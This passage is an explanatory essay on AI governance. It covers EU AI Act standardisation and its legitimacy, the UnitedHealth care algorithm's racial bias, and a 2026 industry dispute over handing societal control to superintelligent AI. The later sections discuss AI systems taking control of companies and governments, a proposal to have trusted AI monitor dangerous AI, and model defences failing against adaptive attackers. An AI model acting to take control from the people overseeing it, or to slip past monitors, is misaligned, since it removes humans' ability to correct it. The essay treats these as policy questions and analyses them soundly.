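5. If satisfied, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Listing creates a *presumption of conformity*. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, so an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Nobody has to use the standard, but a company that chooses another method must prove that the method is good enough. The presumption extends only to the requirements that a listed standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its request to the standards bodies. For example, a company that follows a cybersecurity standard is not presumed to have representative data.

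The Commission can send back a poor draft standard. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. After a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it does not meet the law's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

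### What certification to ISO/IEC 42001 shows

Companies can already get a certificate for a different standard, the international ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers an organisation's *management system* for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to develop or use the technology. To be certified, the organisation has to show an outside auditor that it sets objectives, assesses risks, considers how its systems affect people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong.

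The certificate is useful evidence that someone is responsible for the credit model, that the company keeps records and that it has a routine for dealing with problems. Massachusetts imposed similar duties on the student lender Earnest. The certificate also comes from an outsider, unlike the company's own declaration under the AI Act.

But the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. One certified company might accept a two-point gap in wrongful refusals between ethnic groups, and another a five-point gap. An auditor could fault either company for ignoring its own limit or for not considering applicants at all, but the standard sets no maximum gap. The certificate therefore does not show that the credit model treats people acceptably, or even that anyone has tested this model for an ethnic gap.

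The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be used to meet the AI Act's requirement to run a quality management system. Both the standard and the requirement concern process, but the Commission decided that the standard was unsuitable because its aims and its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation relates to its own objectives, while the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company using the standard's definition could list a lawsuit from rejected applicants as a risk to its business, but under the Act's definition it has to start from the harm to the applicants.

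### The objection that standards bodies lack a mandate

In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that AI standards will raise hard questions of value that technical expertise cannot answer. Engineers writing a standard for a lawnmower can assume everyone agrees that the blade should not cut anyone's foot, but a committee writing a standard on bias has no such agreement. If the committee required equal false positive rates, it would take a side in the kind of dispute that Amsterdam's model provoked, without a democratic mandate to do so. Standard-setting also tends to exclude the public and people without technical expertise.

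The committee could avoid this by writing down only what its members and others already agree on. Laux and colleagues find that one major standards body has usually done so. They warn that such a standard would give a false sense of safety because it would leave the hard question to the developer. In the credit example, the committee would tell the company to assess its ethnic gap and reduce it appropriately, and the company would decide whether two points was appropriate.

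The checklist that the Commission uses to review standards contains a similar tension. A standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements but also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A rule on how long to keep records may meet both demands. A rule on acceptable bias cannot, because a committee has to interpret the law to set a limit, and without a limit the choice is left open.

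Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not find out whom the committee's experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, along with minutes and working documents.

The European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission had no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers,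 small firms and the environment, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC for its work on all kinds of standards. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

Groups representing small firms and consumers have some influence on the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the group drafting the risk-management standard. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to the first finished standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

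The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply lists the outcome as no maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness.

### How far the replies answer the objection

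The Commission mainly replies that elected legislators keep control of the *essential requirements*, the goals set in the law, and leave only technical details to standards bodies. Europe has regulated products this way since 1985. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development. In 2024 the Court recognised an overriding public interest in access to these standards. The Commission argues that this interest does not extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect.

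This reply works well where the law states a clear goal, such as keeping logs or resisting cyberattacks, but much less well for residual risk, because legislators did not define "acceptable". Whoever defines it makes a political choice as well as a technical one. The Commission's review does not fully solve this problem, because the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law's requirements.

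Laux and colleagues recommend that standards require disclosure instead of fixing limits. A standard could make the company measure its model's errors in several specified ways, compare the results across groups and publish them. Those with legal responsibility for a decision could then judge whether the gap between groups was acceptable in their own setting. Medical devices offer a precedent. The European rules for them use similar words about residual risk, and the main standard on managing those risks sets no acceptable level but requires manufacturers to write down their criteria in advance and apply them.

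For the credit model, disclosure would most help the bank, which could compare rival products and reject one with a large gap if they all reported the same measure. A loan applicant would gain less, because she does not choose the bank's software. New York City's experience suggests that companies will avoid publishing bad results if they can, so a disclosure standard would need an authority that checks who has published and questions the figures. The committee would still have to make a value judgement in choosing the measures and the groups.

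Firms have good reason to want standards despite these problems. A company that risks a €15 million fine needs to know before launch what it has to do, and a small provider can't afford to develop its own method and defend it in court. Loan applicants may also benefit if every lender has to run the same test. But a clear rule written by a regulator could offer the same benefits, and Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own *common specifications* if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

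The objection is therefore strong against letting a committee set a limit on bias by itself, but not against having a standard. Without a standard, the provider decides what is acceptable with even less scrutiny, because a company's internal thresholds do not go through a public enquiry. It would be better for legislators or regulators to choose the fairness measure and the limit after hearing from the people affected, and for the committee to specify how to carry out the measurement.

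### The bank's fundamental-rights impact assessment

The Act separately requires the bank to carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before it first uses the model. Public bodies must do this for most high-risk systems in Annex III, and private companies must do it for credit scoring and for life and health insurance pricing.

The bank must describe how it will use the model, including how often and for how long. It must identify which groups the model may affect and what harm it could do them. It must also explain how staff will oversee the model and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the supervisory authority.

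The assessment could catch problems that the provider cannot see. For example, the software company doesn't know whether the bank's loan officers have two minutes or 20 to review a refusal. The question about complaints might also have helped Goldman Sachs before it launched the Apple Card.

But the bank carries out the assessment itself, and the Act sets no level of harm at which the bank must abandon the model. The bank does not have to publish the assessment or consult the people affected, although the Act's introductory text encourages consultation. It may also reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case. Amsterdam did more than the Act requires when it consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check, but it went ahead against the council's advice.

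The omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. The bank can refer to its existing privacy assessment where the two overlap, and the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, must produce a questionnaire with an automated tool. This will save repeated work, but it also increases the risk that banks treat the assessment as another form to fill in, since a bank can answer every question without changing how it lends.

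### The position in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. Many countries were also slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The omnibus, which postponed the duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start.

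| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, including credit, life and health insurance, welfare and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus mostly provided more time. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Finishing the standards could clarify those demands but would not remove them, so it would not answer her criticism.

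Only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, is finished and listed. It covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, records that its official listing took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals mainly with how a company organises its work. The standard matters less to a bank that builds its own credit model, because the Act lets banks meet most of the quality-management duty by following existing rules on their internal governance.

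The other standards, including the one on risk management, were still in development in October. The Commission has said it could publish guidance to fill the gaps.

Many credit models may remain outside the rules even after December 2027. The omnibus confirms that a system on the market before that date does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Lenders often retrain their models on recent data, and it is unclear whether ordinary retraining counts as such a change. A provider that wants to avoid the new duties therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design alone afterwards, even if a redesign would narrow the gap between groups.

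## Arguments for and against governance alongside technical safety work

Under the AI Act, a public authority can act against a credit model that has passed all its provider's tests. Defenders of such rules argue that a test can measure the wrong thing, and that parts that each work properly can still cause harm together. They also argue that a company may have no right to choose the objectives of a system that holds power over other people, and that it has little reason to look for harm to others.

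### An accurate model with the wrong target

Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the hospital model that underestimated the severity of Black patients' illnesses was part of Impact Pro, a product sold by UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals used its scores to fill expensive places in programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict what their care would cost the next year.

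In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital system they studied automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

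The cost predictions, however, were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, care later cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

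Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted annual cost of at least $6,000. A white patient then qualifies with three conditions, but a Black patient needs four. A more accurate cost model would only apply this difference more consistently.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models in the same way on different targets:

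| What the model predicted | Share of all costs from the top 3% of patients | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

Within days of the study, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In their letter, they said state law forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers were meanwhile working with the developer on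 a remedy, Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported. In one example, looking at more than future cost reduced the bias by 84%.

Because UnitedHealth's defence was accurate, the case strongly supports the specification argument that nobody can tell from a good score that the target was wrong. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that finding such a mismatch requires governance. Researchers found this one with statistics, and developers could run the same analysis. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the less biased target using records from only 1,024 patients.

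One reply is that Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the algorithm's data. Most companies keep theirs private, and a law could require them to open it to outsiders. Another is that what the algorithm should predict depends partly on the programme's purpose. These programmes exist in part to save money, so a hospital that pays for care has a reason to predict cost, while a patient would want the algorithm to predict illness. Statistics can show how each choice affects patients but cannot settle whose purpose should come first.

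### Harm without a broken part

UnitedHealth said that the score was only one of many pieces of information, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Doctors considered patients above the 55th percentile and could use their own judgement, but this made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference that could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2%.

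Kroll and colleagues argue that people are generally poor backups for automation, because they lose track of a situation they are not actively controlling. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the company had assigned her to watch a machine that usually needed no help. Systems safety tries to explain this kind of failure.

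The paper's main example of harm without a failed part is the Chernobyl disaster. Operators insisted they had followed procedures, and according to the paper, investigators did not trace the accident to any single component. Engineers had made seemingly minor changes to the control rods and kept inadequate records, and operators could run the reactor in ways its designers had not intended. Kroll and colleagues also mention that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored design flaws, so the parts "worked" only in the sense that they behaved as their designers expected.

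The argument has two premises: harm can come from interactions between software, staff and institutions, and tests of the software alone do not cover those interactions. Both seem right, but they do not by themselves show that the remedy is law. Most of the paper's remedies are for organisations to adopt themselves, such as appointing critics who have access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but managers launched anyway. The paper concludes that an organisation has to agree in advance to treat such a warning as decisive, which OpenAI had not done when its testers doubted the GPT-4o update.

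A law can require a company to appoint a critic, but making managers listen is much harder. Kroll and colleagues are wary of audits and documentation that organisations adopt without checking whether they reduce harm, so their argument also counts against some forms of governance. Their evidence also comes mostly from disasters. Many organisations work in a hurry without causing a disaster, so a list of accidents can't show how much each bad habit raises the risk.

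### Who has the right to set the objectives

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system safely pursue the objectives its developers intend. Abiri argues that even if this work succeeded, it would not show that anyone had the right to set those objectives. His main example is social media. The platforms made it much easier to speak and organise, yet people questioned why a few companies should decide who gets heard. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In Abiri's view, such a board can make Meta's use of its power look fairer, but it cannot justify Meta having that power.

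He proposes three principles, which would change the hospital programme as follows:

- *Integration* means making the rules in institutions that the public already recognises. A health regulator, and not a software company, might decide whether extra care should go to the sickest patients or the costliest.
- *Familiarity* means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people know and can use. The hospital would publish its selection rule in plain language and announce any changes.
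- *Contestation* means a real second look. A patient whom the model passed over could get a prompt, impartial review that had the power to give her a place.

Abiri would reserve the strictest requirements for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes. This answers the objection that the public doesn't vote on the design of ordinary products such as washing machines.

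The weakest step in Abiri's argument is the move from what people believe to what they are owed. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, so he can predict that people will resist AI systems whose rules they had no part in making, but this doesn't prove that those systems wrong them. He also cites experiments in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in which presenting a policy as lawful raised its perceived legitimacy even when the policy was online censorship. A company or government could use the same techniques to win acceptance for a bad rule, a danger Abiri recognises and calls "legitimacy-washing". But a separate moral argument, for instance about democracy, is needed to explain why the public should help make the rules even when people would be content not to.

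### Who pays for the harm

Companies have good reason to test for faults that will cost them money. Suppose a lender could spend $200,000 on a bias test that would prevent $1 million in losses to wrongly refused applicants. If it skips the test, it expects to lose only $50,000 through complaints and lost business. The test would prevent harm worth five times its cost, but the lender saves $150,000 by not running it. If a new law let applicants sue, and the lender expected to compensate a quarter of the harm, its own expected loss would rise to $300,000 and it would save money by running the test.

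The same reasoning applies to the hospital algorithm. A hospital would notice if the model predicted costs badly, but patients who missed out on a nurse would probably never know they had.

Kroll and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how business pressure can crowd out safety work. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, and Boeing did not tell pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

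This example doesn't fit the simple version of the argument well, because Boeing itself bore enormous losses. Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Companies evidently also neglect risks to themselves when the savings come now and the losses might come later, so making them liable may not be enough. Regulators also did not stop the 737 MAX, despite having one of the strictest safety regimes in any industry, so governance helps with bad incentives only if the overseer can resist the same pressure.

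### Whether people accept whatever favours them

If people call a system fair whenever it benefits them, their approval is poor evidence that it is fair. In an online experiment, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*) found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The decision affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

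Outrage is an unreliable guide too. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they saw less prejudice behind it. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. A company that replaces a biased recruiter with equally biased software may therefore face less public pressure to change, which strengthens the incentives argument.

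Self-interest only partly explains whether people accept a decision. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say, received neutral and respectful treatment, and heard reasons they understand. Many of Kiviat's respondents likewise objected to some kinds of insurance data for reasons unrelated to their own premiums.

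These findings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to decide whether a system is acceptable by polling the people it affects. They weaken the other arguments much less, because Black patients with more illnesses got less help whether or not anyone was angry about it.

### Rules that are captured, reversed or costly

Critics of regulation worry about *capture*, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. AI companies are trying to influence the rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examines recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds many proposals for regulation but no clear rules, along with objections from competitors, campaigners and governments. This lobbying does not show that anyone has captured a regulator, and companies may sincerely want rules that also suit them.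 Still, a large developer can afford compliance work that would put a small one out of business, so its support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule protects the public.

Capture can also happen after a law passes. Abiri describes research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on organisations that win deference from the legal system by displaying policies, training and review boards that change little in practice. The AI Act's vague wording on "acceptable" risk leaves room for this.

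Rules can also disappear, as the American effects test for credit did after almost 50 years. A developer's training target is no more permanent, since the company can change it overnight without inviting comments. But a developer that has built its safety work around a legal duty may drop that work when the duty ends.

The most practical worry is that a rule may hurt the people it should protect. Young women's car premiums probably rose relative to young men's after Europe's equality ruling, and Britain's ban on loyalty penalties raised prices for new customers. In the hospital case, switching off Impact Pro would have carried a similar risk. UnitedHealth said the tool used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. Without it, hospitals might have turned to another tool that predicted cost, or lost information that helped some of the patients the regulators wanted to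 protect. Changing what the tool predicted was a much better remedy than a ban, although the regulators' threat may have made the company more willing to change it.

### Principles drawn from public input

Perhaps technical work can address some of these value questions directly. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed *constitutional AI*, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Developers normally write the list, but they could ask the public for principles instead.

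In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tested this idea. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the results into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on principles Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and was about as good at language and maths.

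The trial shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is less useful for settling disagreements, because the researchers kept principles with broad support and left out those that divided participants. Nearly everyone could vote for a principle such as "be fair" and still disagree about which error rate Amsterdam should equalise. The participants were also all American, while people use chatbots all over the world.

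Abiri's proposal, *public constitutional AI*, would give the public's input authority. A public institution would adopt the principles, publish its reasons and be required to follow the public's recommendations or justify departing from them. In the trial, by contrast, the company decided whether to ask the public, what to ask and what to do with the answers. Abiri accepts that one set of principles is unlikely to win recognition everywhere, and suggests countries could add local rules to a shared base.

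The trial is therefore a partial answer to the authority argument. A company that takes public input seriously will probably choose better objectives, but people who dislike its choice still have no way to overrule it.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

These questions become much harder if AI systems make better decisions than people in most fields. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any human. Supporters of this view argue that, similarly, once self-driving cars have a better safety record than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less.

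Mills's account of employees' views comes from unnamed sources, but she also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

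Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

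Observers disagree about how to read Amodei's post. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that it did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

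If we take Amodei's position at face value, he accepts the central step of Abiri's argument, that better performance does not confer a right to rule. The comparison with self-driving cars omits this step. Better performance is a persuasive reason to accept self-driving cars because nearly everyone agrees that a car should arrive without hitting anyone, but people disagree about who should get welfare or a hospital's extra nurses.

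Those examples also blur Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task. Smart Check would have completed one narrow task, screening applications, but for the people it flagged, it would have been part of the government. A society could hand AI systems a great deal of power one task at a time without deciding to. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance and politics.

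Building AI is one of these tasks. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September. Amodei thinks AI may need limits on how independently it builds its successors. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what their companies build. All of these companies earn money by automating more work, so by the incentives argument, outsiders have a reason not to rely on any chief executive's view of what the limits should be.

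Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said in a lecture that people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies because they consider it inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected rule by a hopefully benevolent AI and called it better than everyone dying. She objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own future. Her objection would hold even if the AI were proven to be perfectly aligned, so safety research alone cannot answer it.

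### Rules that depend on technical methods

A decision to keep people in control of AI also needs a workable way to carry it out. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that most AI companies know a handover of control to AI is unpopular but have no workable alternative. It discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor others and keep the dangerous ones from getting ahead. By Mowshowitz's account, the proposal would also require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one. The only option Mowshowitz considers less bad than a handover is not building superintelligent AI, and governments would still need a way to check that nobody was building it.

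Gaps in testing already limit how well regulators can enforce rules on ordinary models. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 300 works on AI governance and security. It finds that defences built against a fixed set of attacks often weaken when attackers adapt, and that evaluations do not adequately reflect the risks of real use. If a law says that a chatbot must resist attempts to extract dangerous instructions, a regulator can enforce it only as well as someone can test for that resistance, and a certificate could be out of date as soon as users discover a new trick.

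This objection is strong against rules about how advanced models will behave in situations nobody has tried, but much weaker elsewhere. Britain's financial regulator needed no advance in AI research to compare the prices that insurers offered new and existing customers. A law can entitle people to reasons for a decision, an appeal or access to data even when nobody fully understands the model. Mowshowitz also mentions a proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that companies report to government how much of their AI development they have automated. Companies could start doing that now, although checking their figures would take some technical skill.

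Governance and technical safety work depend on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that evidence from robustness tests can support purchasing rules and certification by outside bodies. Without such rules, a developer can run a good test and ignore the result.

### The case for reforming institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that alignment should be only one of many defences against AI risks. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so keeping a few companies' models well behaved would not be enough. They put more weight on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. For instance, better-protected computer networks reduce the damage from an AI-assisted attack whichever model the attacker uses.

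Kapoor and colleagues also want to change institutions, and criticise people who treat existing rules and professions as fixed. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make trials faster and more efficient, whereas some people conclude that AI will change little and others assume that a superintelligent system will remove the delay. They also see a downside to resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. On this view, institutions have to justify their rules by the results, just as developers should.

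Their case depends on institutions having time to adapt. They believe the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. The slow work on Colorado's bias tests and Europe's technical standards fits that belief, but also shows how far regulators could fall behind if the belief is wrong. The danger would be greatest if AI took over AI research and each generation quickly built a better one. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.
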